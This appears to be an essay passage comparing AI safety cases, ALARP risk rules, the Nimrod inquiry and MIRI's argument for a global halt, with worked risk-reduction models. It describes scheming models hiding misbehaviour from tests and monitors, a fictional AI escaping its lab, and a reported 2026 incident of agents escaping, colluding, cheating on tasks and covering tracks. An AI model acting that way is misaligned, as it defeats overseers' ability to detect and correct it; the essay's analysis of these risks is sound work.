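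Shlegeris doubts that AI companies should take inspiration from safety engineering at all. In the 2024 discussion on *Buck's Shortform*, a page where he posts brief notes, he pointed out that aircraft and nuclear reactors are dangerous mostly because they are extremely complicated, whereas the risks AI companies want to rule out come from an adversary, either a person or the AI itself. The security engineer Ross Anderson describes this as the difference between Murphy's Law and Satan's Law. Unlike a crack in a wing, a scheming model might wait to cause harm until no one is inspecting it.

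AI agents are also built differently from airliners, which have a huge number of parts that engineers understand and can test. An agent may be a fairly simple arrangement of software around a single component that nobody understands. Another participant said this makes the work of making agents safe more like protecting an organisation from a disloyal employee than like most safety engineering.

Shlegeris also objected to the claim in *Affirmative safety* that high-stakes industries often require evidence of acceptable risk. He told one of its authors that this isn't true of industries that face intelligent enemies, so standard practice doesn't support the proposal.

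Scholl agreed that nobody can make a strong safety case for an AI that might turn against its developers. But he blamed this on a lack of skill, and thought the main purpose of alignment research has traditionally been to gain that skill. He found it horrifying that there might not be time to become as confident about the most powerful AI systems as engineers are about a single airliner, and he wanted people to notice how different this is from the risks they normally accept. Shlegeris agreed that it was horrifying, and admitted he had assumed a safety case must treat the AI as an adversary, when in theory a developer might be able to show that it isn't one.

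Shlegeris is right that Britain's nuclear industry, which has used safety cases since 1965, provides little evidence of how well they work against an opponent that can plan. Developers can still be asked for proof, because a safety case can take an adversary into account. The control argument in *Safety Cases* assumes that the AI will use the best strategy it has, and the trial attacks in the worked example are based on the same assumption. But a developer can't infer a failure rate from a long run of good behaviour, as an engineer might for a valve. This makes a convincing case harder to produce, but it is little reason to ask for less evidence.

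### The regulator's freedom to approve

Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, raised a political objection in the same discussion. A law can list what a company must do, or it can require the company to satisfy a regulator. Ngo thinks safety cases are close to the second kind and give the regulator a huge amount of freedom. A regulator who doesn't worry about scheming could approve a case that barely mentions it. Even a worried regulator might come under pressure to approve a weak case because "it's in the national interest".

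The *Affirmative safety* author replied that any regulator can give in to pressure or focus on the wrong things, so this objection applies to flexible rules in general. Ngo answered that a fixed list is less vulnerable, at least once the law has passed. Someone else pointed out that American regulators must take comments from a wide range of outsiders, which limits how arbitrary they can be.

Buhl and colleagues think requiring safety cases could make regulatory capture either more or less likely. Industry lobbyists may find it easier to influence how a rule is written than how a particular system is reviewed. But reviews depend on subjective judgements, which leave more room for favours. Regulators who never have to work out what good practice is may also come to rely on the industry's expertise. Safety cases can be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders may struggle to check whether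 the regulator is doing its job. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators publish their standards for review and explain individual decisions.

They prefer safety cases to fixed rules when experts can't say which precautions would be enough, the risk is high, and the requirement covers only a few rich companies. They think most of these conditions probably apply to the leading AI developers, though they call high risk only "possible" because experts disagree about how high the risk is.

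Clymer and colleagues propose that outside experts write a *risk case* arguing that the system is dangerous, and that the regulator hear both sides, as in a trial. This might help with Ngo's worry, though they designed it to keep reviewers from overlooking what a developer has left out. An official determined to approve a bad safety case could still do so, but would have to overrule a detailed written objection.

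### The Nimrod

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire and exploded over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked onto a very hot pipe, in a part of the aircraft that the crew couldn't reach and that had no automatic fire suppression. The design had allowed this to happen for decades. The manufacturer had finished a safety case for the Nimrod the year before, and it concluded that the aircraft was safe.

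The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry and published his findings in *The Nimrod Review* in 2009. The safety case had taken nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to passages quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review* records that BAE Systems wrote the safety case with a Ministry of Defence team, and that the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. The people involved widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years.

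*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech to the nuclear industry, reports that nobody who flew or maintained the Nimrod at its home base had helped write its safety case, and very few knew it existed. The manufacturer handed it over during a PowerPoint presentation. About 40 percent of the risks were still open or lacked proper safeguards, including the one that killed the crew.

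He found similar problems in other military safety cases. They were long and hard to read, and they gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Auditors checked whether people had followed the process but paid little attention to the quality of the argument. He also warned about the flow charts that engineers use to lay out these arguments, some of which he had seen stretch to several yards. The top box contains the claim that the system is safe, and it is easy to fill in the rest of the chart to support it.

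An AI company could easily repeat these mistakes. After releasing many models without a catastrophe, its staff may also feel that the next one is safe anyway. The company would be writing a safety case for its own product, with billions of dollars depending on the result. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks writing safety cases would be bad for researchers' judgement because they would have to argue that a model is safe. Clymer disagrees and expects most of the benefit of safety cases to come from clearer thinking. Working on them made Clymer pay more attention to faults too rare to appear in tests but common enough to appear once millions of people use a model.

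Haddon-Cave still supported safety cases. He calls them "invaluable", and in a passage reproduced in Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, he concluded that a careful one would have prevented the accident. He wanted to rename them "risk cases", make them much shorter and give the people who use the equipment a major part in writing them. He also recommended that the regulator and the armed services draw them up instead of industry. That recommendation is a problem for anyone who wants AI developers to carry the burden of proof, since the company would be writing the argument. In *Nimrod Review*, a statement from December 2009, he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including a new approach to safety cases.

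Most practitioners believe that safety cases work, according to Buhl and colleagues, but little empirical research has tested this, partly because it is difficult to count accidents that didn't happen. Sujan and colleagues (2016) also report a lack of evidence that safety cases help regulators oversee an industry. The Nimrod is therefore an example of what can go wrong, but nobody knows how typical it was.

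### What safety engineers think AI researchers get wrong

Some specialists in safety engineering think AI researchers have borrowed the name "safety case" and left out much of the method's substance. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object most to the timing. Clymer and colleagues, and much of the later work, concentrate on the decision to release a system. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they start designing the system and update it until the system is retired. An aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions people made throughout its development, and passing flight tests is only part of the evidence. An AI developer who trains a model first and then looks for reasons to release it has missed the chance to make it safer by design.

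Feakins and colleagues also criticize one published AI safety case for going straight from test results to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, without the argument that should connect them. Clymer and colleagues want to turn parts of a safety case into fixed standards where possible, but Feakins and colleagues consider flexibility the whole point of the method. They also object to reviewing a risk case alongside a safety case. They say that risk cases were meant to replace safety cases, and that the Ministry of Defence has reviewed and rejected risk cases.

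AI researchers are also vague about which harms count. For example, it is unclear whether a model with somewhat wrong aims is a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues want developers to settle such questions, and who gets to decide them, at the start.

Their alternative begins with a list of hazards. The developer removes each hazard if possible, and otherwise makes it less likely or less harmful. Someone with the authority to decide then accepts the remaining risk or pays for more work, and the developer records the decision. For example, a company can't remove everything relevant to chemical and biological weapons from its training data, because there is too much data. It can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, then add another layer of training to catch some of what gets through. Training the model to refuse may make it more inclined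 to flatter its users, and a named person would have to decide whether to accept that.

Their sample safety case covers these weapons and scheming, and it uses separate evidence gathered during development, at release and afterward. Gathering evidence at each stage would probably have helped with the Nimrod, whose safety case came decades after the important design decisions.

It is less clear that better engineering practice would establish a very low risk of catastrophe. As an example of risk reduction, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut scheming from over 10 percent to under 1 percent, and they suggest the developer might accept the remaining risk. But those percentages measure how often models misbehaved in tests. A model that recognised the tests could get the same score, and even an accurate figure wouldn't measure the chance of a catastrophe. Better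 engineering practice would make a safety case more honest and more useful, but the developer would still need to find out what the model is aiming at.

### As low as reasonably practicable

Feakins and colleagues also point to a rule that British regulators use for risks nobody can eliminate. The company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The rule goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine, and *ALARP "at a glance"*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, explains how inspectors apply it. A company has to adopt a safety measure unless the cost is *grossly disproportionate* to the benefit. Spending £1 million would be grossly disproportionate if it prevented five bruised knees, but not if it prevented an explosion that could kill 150 people.

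This is stricter than an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits, because a company may have to pay for a measure that costs more than its benefits are worth. HSE has no general formula for how much more. As a rule of thumb, nuclear inspectors have used a factor of up to three for risks to workers, two for low risks to the public and ten for high ones. Suppose a measure would save one life every two years on average, and the regulator values a life at £2 million, so the benefit is £1 million a year. With a factor of ten, the company would have to adopt the measure even if it cost nearly £10 million a year.

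ALARP therefore lies between the two goals. A company has to go beyond the cheap measures and keep adding more until the next one would cost far too much for what it achieves. The remaining risk may still be substantial. In its guidance, HSE warns inspectors that accidents will sometimes happen even when a company has done everything the rule requires.

For AI catastrophe, though, the rule would be much closer to high assurance. The company in the earlier example, which would accept ten days of delay a year, declined to isolate its models on a separate network because this would take 40 days. Isolation would have cut the risk of catastrophe by six percentage points. An inspector who believed that figure could not call 40 days grossly disproportionate. Cutting the risk of human extinction by even a tenth of a percentage point would save eight million lives on average, which at £2 million each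 comes to £16 trillion. A company could avoid this conclusion only by disputing the probabilities, which would be easy because they are guesses.

ALARP also has an upper limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial accidents, describes three regions of risk that the regulator first defined for nuclear power in 1992. Risk in the lowest region is broadly acceptable. In the middle region, people may tolerate it if the company has made it as low as reasonably practicable. In the top region, it is unacceptable however much the company has spent on safety, except in "extraordinary circumstances", according to slides from a meeting of British pipeline operators (UKOPA 2006). A 20 percent chance of catastrophe would presumably be far inside the top region, even if the company had adopted every cheap measure to bring it down from 30 percent. The company would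 probably argue that its circumstances are extraordinary because a less careful rival will build the same system if it doesn't.

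## The case that neither goal is enough without a much larger change of course

A company can use a less careful rival as an excuse only while that rival is free to carry on. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants governments to stop both companies. After years of studying how to make advanced AI behave as intended, MIRI announced in 2024 that it was putting policy and public communication ahead of that research. It aimed to persuade the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide, because it believed that nothing less would keep misaligned AI from destroying humanity.

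### Why MIRI expects disaster

The best-known version of the argument is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. In a passage quoted by The Decoder, they write that if anyone builds an artificial superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". A superintelligence is an AI that far surpasses people in every ability, including science, business and war.

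MIRI's essay *The Problem* argues that AI doesn't stop improving when it reaches human level. In Go, it went in a single year from never having won a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. The essay also argues that a superintelligence would very probably pursue goals, and that they would very probably be the wrong ones. Developers adjust an enormous number of numerical values inside a model until it does well in training, rather than writing its aims into it, and many different aims could produce the same good results. Yudkowsky and Soares think this is closer to alchemy than to science, according to Albergotti's *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast* (2025). The essay argues that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal even if it had nothing against people, because it would seek resources that they need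 to live.

In the book's fictional example, an AI escapes from its lab, runs copies of itself on computers nobody is watching and eventually releases a virus. In *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* (2026), Gioino reports that Soares thinks a real AI would probably be quicker. Soares compares his confidence to predicting a chess game against the grandmaster Magnus Carlsen, where he is sure of the result but less sure which piece will deliver checkmate. This is a fair answer to anyone who demands to know exactly how an AI would win, but it depends on the assumption that the AI would be playing against us, which is one of the main points in dispute.

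### What a cheap safeguard is worth

Suppose AI could cause a catastrophe at two stages, first when it is about as capable as people and again once it is superhuman. Suppose also that the risk at the first stage is 20 percent. Basic safeguards would halve that risk, but they would not reduce the risk from superhuman AI.

| Risk at the superhuman stage | Total risk without safeguards | Total risk with safeguards |
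|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 − (0.8 × 0.9) = 28% | 1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 19% |
| 95% | 1 − (0.8 × 0.05) = 96% | 1 − (0.9 × 0.05) = 95.5% |

The same safeguards reduce overall risk by nine percentage points on the view that superhuman AI would probably turn out fine, but by only half a point on MIRI's view, because nearly everyone they save from the first disaster would then die in the next one.

Karnofsky would object to the assumption that early safeguards don't reduce the later risk. He hopes they will let people use human-level AI to work out how to make its successors safe. If that lowered the later risk from 95 to 50 percent, the total risk would fall to 55 percent, and the early safeguards would be extremely valuable. But he also told 80,000 Hours that the best strategy for a misaligned AI might be to do nothing wrong and wait while people put it in charge of more and more. Researchers would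 then have little convincing evidence of a problem, and they might be relying on that same AI for their safety research.

### Why a company's safety case might be false confidence

Three MIRI staff members, speaking for themselves and not for all of MIRI, also doubt that AI companies understand the risk well enough to show that it is low. In *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, Collman, Rogero and Brewer reviewed the published safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, most of them from early 2025. They think a company should estimate the total risk it is creating and stop if the risk exceeds the expected benefits, but none of the five policies included a process for assigning probabilities to the dangers.

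They compare the situation to walking into a minefield, where you have to avoid the mines you can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow avoid the ones you can't detect yet. The companies mostly work on the dangers they can already detect. Meta, for example, would consider a danger only if its staff could identify a causal path to the catastrophe and simulate part of it. The companies also trust tests too much. A test shows the least a model can do, since users may later find a better way to bring out a dangerous skill, but companies often treat the result as the most it can do.

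In its 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it didn't understand highly persuasive AI well enough to include it in its commitments. It also promised to make a compelling case that it wasn't leaving out any threat that posed a substantial risk. Collman and colleagues point out that to keep that promise, Anthropic would have to argue that the risk from persuasion is small, not just that it's poorly understood.

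Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but wasn't speaking for it, has since offered an argument along these lines. Political campaigns spend huge amounts of money and talent trying to change people's votes, but researchers find only tiny effects, so he doubts that adding more intelligence would achieve much. He gave no number, and he does worry about people becoming totally loyal to AI companions. Outsiders can still examine this argument and disagree with it, which they can't do with a gap in a policy.

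Google DeepMind's policy covered scheming but proposed only one safeguard, software that would monitor the model's written reasoning. Collman and colleagues ask what would do the monitoring, since the model might outwit a weaker AI and a copy of the model might collude with it. DeepMind didn't estimate the chance that it would fail to notice when monitoring was no longer enough.

A company could leave the same gaps in a safety case. It would also have a strong incentive to produce a low risk estimate. Collman and colleagues expect that an honest estimate would scare off investors and make politicians ask whether frontier AI companies should exist.

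None of this shows that the risk is high, though. A company that has never estimated its risk might be running a small one. You also need the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book to get from "nobody has shown that this is safe" to "this will probably kill everyone". Someone who rejects that argument could accept every criticism of the five policies and conclude only that companies should write much better safety cases.

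### An enforced halt

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a MIRI report, compares several ways the world might handle advanced AI. Governments could regulate it as lightly as they do now, one country could take control of AI development everywhere, or rival countries could slow each other down with threats of sabotage. The report finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in every scenario except "Off Switch and Halt", in which countries build the ability to stop dangerous AI work and then agree to stop it.

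*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for MIRI, presents a draft agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict certain kinds of research, while letting people keep using today's safe AI. The halt in AI development would last until it could continue without a risk of catastrophe.

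In October 2026 Soares said that countries should treat a rogue superintelligence as a threat at least as serious as nuclear weapons, and that he could imagine supporting air strikes on Canadian data centres if they had a real chance of producing one. Asked what he would do with unlimited money, he said he would buy the supply chain for AI chips and cut off everyone's access.

The halt would end only when someone produced what is, in effect, a safety case, showing that development was safe enough to resume. MIRI and the advocates of high assurance would therefore both require such a case. They disagree about whether companies could produce one within a few years, and about whether it is enough to put the burden of proof on each developer without first stopping all of them. The length of the halt would depend heavily on the evidence governments demanded. It might be short if they accepted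 an argument that monitoring would contain a misaligned AI, but it could last for decades if they insisted on understanding the AI's aims.

### Why 10 or 20 percent is also too much

You don't have to share MIRI's estimates to think companies should stop. Shlegeris, whose work on basic safeguards features heavily in this dispute, has made the moral argument against one of his own plans. In a 2023 talk, he described how a company might align very powerful AI if it had to do so soon. He later added a note saying his attitude in the talk now seemed "way too blasé". He thought there was roughly a 10 to 20 percent chance of an AI takeover if companies followed this kind of plan and deployed such AI within ten years. He called it totally unacceptable for companies to impose that risk on the world unilaterally.

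Shlegeris said a 10 to 20 percent chance of takeover had come to feel "pretty chill and low" because his own estimate used to be much higher and he often argued with people who thought takeover was far more likely than he did. Conversations with other safety researchers led him to think it plausible that people should aim for an overall risk of about 1 percent, partly by having companies automate AI research over a decade instead of a year.

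He still thought it was worth getting companies to follow a plan at least as good as his, because otherwise they would probably do something even riskier. Both of his conclusions can be right. Taking one of two bullets out of a six-shot revolver cuts the risk in Russian roulette from 33 to 17 percent. Removing the bullet is worthwhile if someone is going to pull the trigger anyway, but a 17 percent risk still doesn't justify playing. Similarly, the moral argument applies most strongly to people who could stop a dangerous project. An employee or campaigner who can't stop it may still do a lot of good by making it somewhat safer.

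The usual defence of taking the risk is that delay does harm too, because about 60 million people die every year and very capable AI might save many of them. If a ten-year delay cut the risk of extinction from 20 to 1 percent, it would save, on average, about 1.5 billion of the eight billion people alive today. Without the delay, AI could prevent at most about 600 million deaths in those ten years. But if the delay cut the risk only from 20 to 15 percent, it would save about 400 million people, and the case for waiting would depend on how much weight you give to future generations.

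Some people think a pause would delay AI progress by far more than ten years. wolajacy (2026) argues in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* that never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. wolajacy thinks rapid progress depends on enormous investment, and that a pause would probably scare investors away and make it difficult to start again. That may be true, but wolajacy also expects chips to keep improving with general technological progress, so the loss of investment would make a pause longer than its supporters intend, but not permanent.

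### Whether a halt is on offer

Karnofsky doubts that asking for strict rules makes them more likely. He believes that if Anthropic had campaigned for a government licensing system when many safety advocates were excited about one, it would have failed and badly damaged its credibility. He expects a dramatic change in political will to come mainly from new evidence, such as an incident that makes the danger concrete.

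Several such incidents occurred in 2026. In its autumn updates, MIRI noted that AI chief executives and over a thousand employees had called for a potential slowdown in the industry. It also compiled statements by the Chinese government and prominent Chinese figures that it considers signs of willingness to cooperate on AI governance. These developments make a halt look less far-fetched than it did in 2024. But voicing support for cooperation is much easier than letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

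Even a small chance of a halt may be worth pursuing if you share MIRI's estimates. Suppose a campaign for a halt that would remove nearly all the risk has a 2 percent chance of success, and a campaign for the basic safeguards in the table has a 50 percent chance. If the total risk is 96 percent, the halt campaign reduces it by about 1.9 percentage points on average and the safeguards campaign by 0.25. If the total risk is 28 percent, the reductions are about 0.6 and 4.5 points. The two sides could therefore agree on each campaign's chance of success and still make opposite choices because they disagree about the total risk.

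### Disputes about the estimates

Soares thinks there is a more than 50 percent chance that humanity has less than a decade left. The expert panel in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey was far less pessimistic, even about a future with rapid AI progress. Kraus (2025) reviews Yudkowsky and Soares's book under a title that challenges their certainty, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) accepts that AI poses many real risks but calls talk of extinction by 2030 an absurd fantasy that has made the situation worse.

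Karnofsky explains in more detail why AI might not want to take over. People sometimes compare AI training to evolution, which "trained" humans to have offspring but left them with many other desires. He replies that evolution was close to the worst possible training for avoiding ambition, because it gave humans a whole lifetime to gain power by any means and rewarded them at the end. AI companies mostly reward models for short tasks with checkable answers, such as writing a piece of code. A career as a software engineer might teach someone to cheat sometimes and play office politics, but it wouldn't necessarily make them want to rule the world.

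He had once expected companies to give an AI an open-ended goal such as making money, leave it alone for a long time and reward it for the result. In July 2025, he said he was surprised by how far they had got without doing this. He admitted that this might not last, and he was much less confident about AI far more capable than people.

Yet when asked to rate how well humanity is handling AI on a scale from 0 to 10, he said "probably pretty close to a 0". He hopes that the people campaigning for a strict international regime succeed, although he thinks some of them are quite ineffective. He thinks modest measures let developers and governments find the problems in rules that a stricter regime would need, and produce better information about the danger. Public alarm, in turn, can make companies accept more of these measures. He finds it so hard to tell which kind of work does more good that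 he advises people to choose the one that suits them. Someone who accepts MIRI's numbers would find this advice much too relaxed.

### What would change their minds

Collman and colleagues invite companies that believe the risk is acceptably low to publish and explain their estimates of the total risk, how reliable their safeguards are, how often tests miss a dangerous ability, and how much risk they are willing to accept. Even a rough estimate such as "a 5% chance of catastrophic outcomes through pathways we have not anticipated" would count, because a 20% risk calls for very different decisions from a 0.2% risk. Collman and colleagues predict that the companies' reasoning would be poor, and they don't say what figure or evidence would satisfy them.

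The book's claim is limited to AI built with present techniques and understanding, so a reliable way to read a model's aims would be a reason to reconsider it. Good behaviour is much weaker evidence, because a scheming AI would behave well too, but it should still count. Suppose you think there is a 50 percent chance that a company's models are dangerously misaligned. You expect a 20 percent chance of catching them doing something alarming in a given year if they are misaligned, and a 1 percent chance if they are harmless. A year without an alarm should lower your estimate to about 45 percent, and a year with one should raise it to about 95 percent.

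*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) recounts how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet and began hacking other companies in July. Groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face, and many tried to cover their tracks. Gioino reports that Soares found the attack encouraging because the public could now see some of what he had been warning about, and there is no known permanent damage. Karnofsky's more optimistic view also depends on warnings arriving while people can still act on them. The agents' behaviour is good evidence that developers can't reliably control what their models aim at, but much weaker evidence that a superintelligence would kill everyone.

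## How risk falls as safety effort grows

The three camps disagree about how high the risk is and how it responds to effort. Suppose a package of basic mitigations cuts the risk of catastrophe from 30 to 20 percent, a drop of ten percentage points. When the risk is already low, a far stricter programme might cut it from 1 to 0.25 percent, a drop of 0.75 points. If the basic package costs $100 million, the strict programme is at least as good value only if it costs $7.5 million or less. It would probably cost much more, because the easy measures would already be in place.

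For a disaster that can happen only once, a one-percentage-point cut in risk is worth the same whether it comes from the basic package or the strict programme. The strict programme removes three quarters of the remaining risk and the basic package only a third, but that larger proportion does not by itself make it more valuable.

Meeting the strict goal cuts risk from 30 to 0.25 percent, a drop of 29.75 percentage points, so it would be unfair to credit it with only the last 0.75. The comparison also depends on how much effort each part of that drop takes. Nobody has measured this for AI, so the curves below use invented numbers for illustration.

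### If each unit of effort removes a third of the risk

The simplest assumption is that each unit of effort, such as a year's work by a large team, removes the same fraction of the remaining risk. If that fraction is a third and the risk starts at 30 percent, the first unit lowers the risk by 10 percentage points, the second by about 7, and each later unit by less than the one before.

| Units of effort | Remaining risk | Points saved by the latest unit |
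|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10 |
| 2 | 13.3% | 6.7 |
| 3 | 8.9% | 4.4 |
| 6 | 2.6% | 1.3 |
| 9 | 0.78% | 0.39 |
| 12 | 0.23% | 0.12 |

It takes about twelve units of safety effort to bring the risk below 0.25 percent, but the first three remove 21 of the original 30 percentage points. The first unit reduces the risk 86 times as much as the twelfth.

Computer security offers some support for a curve of this general shape. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies a 2002 result by Gordon and Loeb to companies that use AI agents. Under broad assumptions, a company should spend at most about 37 percent of its expected loss on protection, and often much less, because the last vulnerabilities cost the most to remove. A company that expects to lose $10 million to attacks should spend at most about $3.7 million preventing them.

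This ceiling is too high to guide spending on extinction risk. At £2 million a life, 37 percent of the expected loss from a 10 percent risk is several times what the whole world produces in a year. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, reaches a similar conclusion from what people pay to avoid ordinary dangers. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death would be worth about $100,000 per person, or $5,000 a year for 20 years. In most of the scenarios Jones considers, spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year on AI risk can be justified without counting future generations, though this depends on how much risk the money removes. So it's hard to argue that removing the last few percentage points of risk isn't worth the money. The better argument for stopping early is that the same people could reduce risk more elsewhere.

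Returns might also fall more slowly than in the table. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) suggests that progress could slow as researchers use up the easy ideas, but that better AI models to experiment on and more researchers working in parallel could speed it up. The paper's guess is that these effects roughly cancel out, so each year of research lowers the risk by about one percentage point, and eliminating a 50 percent risk takes about 50 years. At that constant rate, going from 1 to 0.25 percent takes nine months and reduces risk as much as any other nine months of research. Reaching the strict goal from 30 percent would still take nearly 30 years, but there would be no reason to stop partway.

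The curve might also flatten well above zero. *AI Safety* (2024) argues that efforts to limit the damage from a harmful AI always pass through "fallible bottlenecks", and that more work may never fully overcome their limits. For example, ten monitoring systems may all send their warnings to the same tired employee. If this leaves a minimum risk of 5 percent, the first few units of effort are still worthwhile, but no company can reach 0.25 percent without replacing the employee. The paper accepts that ordinary safeguards can be valuable, and its argument gives no reason to think the minimum is 5 percent rather than 0.05 percent.

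### The logistic success curve

Yudkowsky thinks small improvements are nearly worthless to a project in deep trouble. He explained why in 2017 in MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an imaginary conversation between Amber, an investor in a company that makes drones to buy and sell goods, and Coral, a security expert. The company's head, Mr. Topaz, isn't worried that someone might trick the drones into handing out money. Amber asks Coral to give him a few tips, starting with the quicker ones because he fears competitors will reach the market first. She says that even raising the chance of secure drones from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable.

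Coral replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. If the odds against Mr. Topaz are 1,000,000 to 1 and the tips make him five times as likely to succeed, the odds become 200,000 to 1, and his chance still rounds to zero. If he started with a 15 percent chance, looking for ways to raise it to 30 or 80 percent could make a lot of sense.

In making her request, Amber is in much the same position as the ten concerned employees, who can introduce only what their colleagues will tolerate. Coral thinks security has to be designed in from the start. For a new kind of system, she expects this to take at least two more years or 50 percent more development time, whichever is less, and she considers that estimate very optimistic.

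If the risk of catastrophe is *p*, the odds are *p*/(1 − *p*). On the logistic curve, each unit of effort divides these odds by the same number, so the reduction in risk from a small amount of extra effort is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*). This product is largest at a risk of 50 percent. It is 0.21 at 30 percent and 0.0099 at 99 percent, so the same small effort lowers risk by about 21 times as many percentage points at 30 percent as at 99 percent.

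A full unit of safety effort, enough to cut the risk from 30 to 20 percent, divides the odds by about 1.7. The table compares this unit with one that always removes a third of the risk.

| Starting risk | Points saved if a unit removes a third | Points saved on the logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 33 | 0.7 |
| 90% | 30 | 6.0 |
| 50% | 16.7 | 13.2 |
| 30% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| 1% | 0.33 | 0.41 |

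The two curves are very different for someone who thinks disaster is almost certain, but nearly the same for someone who puts the risk at 30 percent or below. You can therefore accept Yudkowsky's curve and still think that basic safeguards are the best use of effort.

Karnofsky rejects the logistic success curve. He wrote in 2026 that he wants to reduce risk at the margin, and that he doesn't think disaster is almost certain unless people adopt dramatically better safety measures than anyone is on track for. But he roughly estimates even odds, which is where the logistic curve is steepest. He seems to disagree with Yudkowsky much more about where humanity is on the curve than about its shape.

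They do disagree about how much one measure depends on the others. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, Karnofsky says his favourite measures can help even if people badly neglect everything else. On the logistic curve, this is barely true when the risk starts at 99 percent. The first unit of effort lowers the risk by only 0.7 percentage points, while the tenth lowers it by more than 12, to about 31 percent. Someone who starts at 99 percent therefore has good reason to want either a very large effort or none.

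Yudkowsky later wrote that the Earth's prospects were in the "basement" of the curve. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, a response to his essay, quotes him saying that doubling the chances of survival there takes them only "from 0% to 0%". It recommends searching for "outs", meaning plans that might really work, such as a promising research strategy or a way for governments to buy time.

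Modest measures are more attractive to a pessimist who is uncertain about the starting risk. Suppose you think there is an 80 percent chance that the risk is 99 percent and a 20 percent chance that it is 50 percent. One unit of effort lowers the risk by 0.7 percentage points if it starts at 99 percent and by 13.2 if it starts at 50 percent. The average reduction is 3.2 points, and more than four fifths of it comes from the case you consider unlikely.

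### A threshold nobody can see

Some work has no value until it is finished, like a hundred-step proof with one step missing. AI alignment might be similar if every safeguard fails against a sufficiently capable AI until researchers learn to identify its aims, and the risk then almost disappears. With a threshold like this, a basic mitigation that falls short doesn't reduce the risk, and neither does an ambitious research programme that stops a year too soon.

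But nobody knows where the threshold is. In the Global Priorities Project's *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014), Owen Cotton-Barratt considers problems that are solved completely once people put in some amount of effort, *D*, and not at all before. If failing to solve the problem means catastrophe, the risk after *x* units of effort is the probability that *D* is greater than *x*. One more unit helps only if *D* falls within that unit. For a small amount of extra effort, the reduction in risk per unit is therefore the probability density of *D* at *x*, which reflects how likely you think it is that the threshold is close to *x*.

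Suppose you think there is a 10 percent chance that the problem takes up to 10 units of effort, a 50 percent chance that it takes 10 to 20, a 30 percent chance that it takes 20 to 30, and a 10 percent chance that it takes more. The risk is then 90 percent after 10 units, 40 percent after 20 and 10 percent after 30. It falls gradually because you are averaging over many points where it could drop suddenly. The second ten units reduce the risk five times as much as the first ten, so returns don't always diminish from the start. If your uncertainty about *D* follows the logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped, the result is exactly Yudkowsky's success curve.

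For research problems, people often don't know even roughly how large *D* is. Cotton-Barratt suggests treating every doubling of effort within some range as equally likely to be enough. If the lowest plausible difficulty is *a* and the highest is *b*, the chance of success by the time people have spent *z* is

log(*z*/*a*) / log(*b*/*a*).

Suppose making advanced AI safe takes somewhere between 1,000 and 1,000,000 researcher-years. That range spans about ten doublings, and if each is equally likely to be the one that suffices, each lowers the risk by about ten percentage points. The first doubling takes 1,000 additional researcher-years, while the last takes 500,000 for the same reduction. Reaching very low risk requires so much more work because the effort must be enough to solve nearly the hardest version of the problem considered possible.

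One exception is when people know a slow method that is sure to work. The probability of success is then concentrated near the amount of effort that method requires. Cotton-Barratt gives the example of a repetitive method that takes 100,000 units of effort, when a quicker one may or may not exist. In that case, the last part of the effort could reduce risk more than all the earlier effort, and stopping early would be a serious mistake. The possibility that the problem has no solution also limits how far any amount of effort can reduce the risk.

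Cotton-Barratt has also argued for a "law of logarithmic returns" in fields with many separate problems, such as an area of research or lobbying for several related policies. AI safety looks more like such a field than like one big proof, at least if misuse, theft and misalignment need different solutions. Solving any of them would help even if the others remained.

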